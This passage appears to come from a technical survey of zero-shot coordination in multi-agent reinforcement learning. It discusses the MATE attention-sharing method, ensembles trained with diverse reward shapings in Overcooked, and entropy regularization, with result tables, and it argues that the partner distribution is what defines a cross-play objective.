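Agents don't need a prior agreement if the task lets them form one while they play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) introduces a method for this called MATE. Each agent's neural network maps the parts of the scene it is attending to, and its partner receives this map one step later. An additional training objective rewards agents for attending to relevant objects and to whatever their partner will attend to next. Other-play prevents them from using arbitrary labels.

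The simplest test is a card game in which two agents have seven steps to deliberate and then each privately pick one of five cards. They get a reward of 1 if they pick the same card. The second test requires two agents to lift apples together, and the third is a kitchen from Overcooked V2 in which only one agent knows the recipe.

| Task | Independent PPO, self-play | Independent PPO, cross-play | MATE, self-play | MATE, cross-play |
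|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 1.0 | about 0.2 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Apples | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Kitchen | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

In the card game, other-play alone stayed at the chance level of 0.2 even in self-play. It could not do better because its agents observed only the cards and the stage of the game, so neither could see what the other did. The attention maps add a communication channel, which changes the observation function and therefore the Dec-POMDP. Even with this channel, agents trained without the additional objective performed at chance, and agents trained without other-play scored perfectly in self-play but at chance in cross-play.

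Developers who want to use MATE must agree on much more than a general idea, because their agents have to be able to send and read these maps. Training also requires a program that detects the relevant objects, and nobody has yet tested the method with people.

### Partners trained for different rewards

Developers may share a goal but train their agents with different rewards. A reward for delivering a meal comes so rarely that they often add smaller ones for useful steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The training reward is then

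$$R'(s,\mathbf{a}) = R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_k w_k f_k(s,\mathbf{a})$$

where $f_k$ measures something like putting an ingredient in a pot and $w_k$ is its weight. Agents trained with different weights have learned in different Dec-POMDPs, even though they later cook in the same kitchen for the same final reward.

Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, prepare for such partners by training ten agents, each with its own set of weights, and letting them vote on every action. The researchers tested this method in three Overcooked kitchens with partners trained on weights that none of the ten had used. The table gives the average reward for the shared goal. The last two columns differ in how the researchers chose the ten sets of weights.

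| Kitchen | One agent | Ten agents, same weights | Ten agents, evenly spread weights | Ten agents, weights chosen by a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 131.4 | 123.2 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Unident_s | 22.5 | 35.8 | 69.7 | 78.5 |

Varying the weights raised the reward by 62.2% to 119.2% compared with ten agents with the same weights. Ten agents with identical weights earned 1.6 to 3.3 times as much as one, so voting accounts for much of the total improvement. The test partners came from ordinary self-play, so this method adapts to the partners an agent is likely to meet instead of relying on a common algorithm.

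### Is a different objective enough?

There is a good case that these experiments leave the Dec-POMDP intact, and that researchers have simply been maximizing the wrong quantity. A pair of agents from different runs is still a joint policy, so the Dec-POMDP tuple determines its expected return, and therefore every entry of a cross-play matrix. The symmetries used in other-play also follow from the tuple. Other-play, as Hu and colleagues define it, is ordinary self-play in a modified Dec-POMDP where each agent sees the task with random labels.

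Entropy regularization, a common technique, adds a bonus for random behaviour to the training objective. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, with a large enough bonus, idealized policy-gradient learning reaches the same joint policy from every starting point in any Dec-POMDP, so cross-play scores equal self-play scores. Independent PPO with a larger bonus than usual set a record for cross-play between seeds in Hanabi.

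Compatible policies can still perform poorly. In the lever game, a very large bonus makes both agents choose almost uniformly among the ten levers, which gives an expected reward of about 0.099. The tenth lever gives a smaller reward than the others, so the agents are slightly less likely to choose it, and making them take their most likely action afterwards does not lead them to it. The same paper gives examples of tasks where the technique cannot find the best policy that respects the symmetries. In MATE's card game, the technique never raised cross-play above chance.

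Choosing an objective also involves decisions that the tuple does not settle. Other-play needs a set of relabellings to average over, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) proposes a wider set that includes transformations other than relabellings. Treutlein and colleagues' more general version of other-play, which can also swap the agents, may require stochastic policies. Since every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic policy, they conclude that modifying the task and running self-play does not work for this version.

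More fundamentally, a cross-play objective is an average over partners. If $D$ is the distribution of the joint policies that partners come from, an agent that takes the first role should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim D}\left[J(\pi_1, \pi'_2)\right]$$

The tuple supplies $J$ but not $D$. In the lever game, three different distributions call for different choices:

| Partner | Best choice | Expected reward |
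|---|---|---|
| Has agreed with the agent on a numbered lever that pays 1 | That lever | 1 |
| Shares no labels but uses other-play | The tenth lever | 0.9 |
| Comes from a separate self-play run | Any of the nine | 0.11 |

Treating the partner's policy as part of the environment gives the agent an ordinary POMDP, but a different one for each of these three partners, as with the two fixed partners in the tiger problem.
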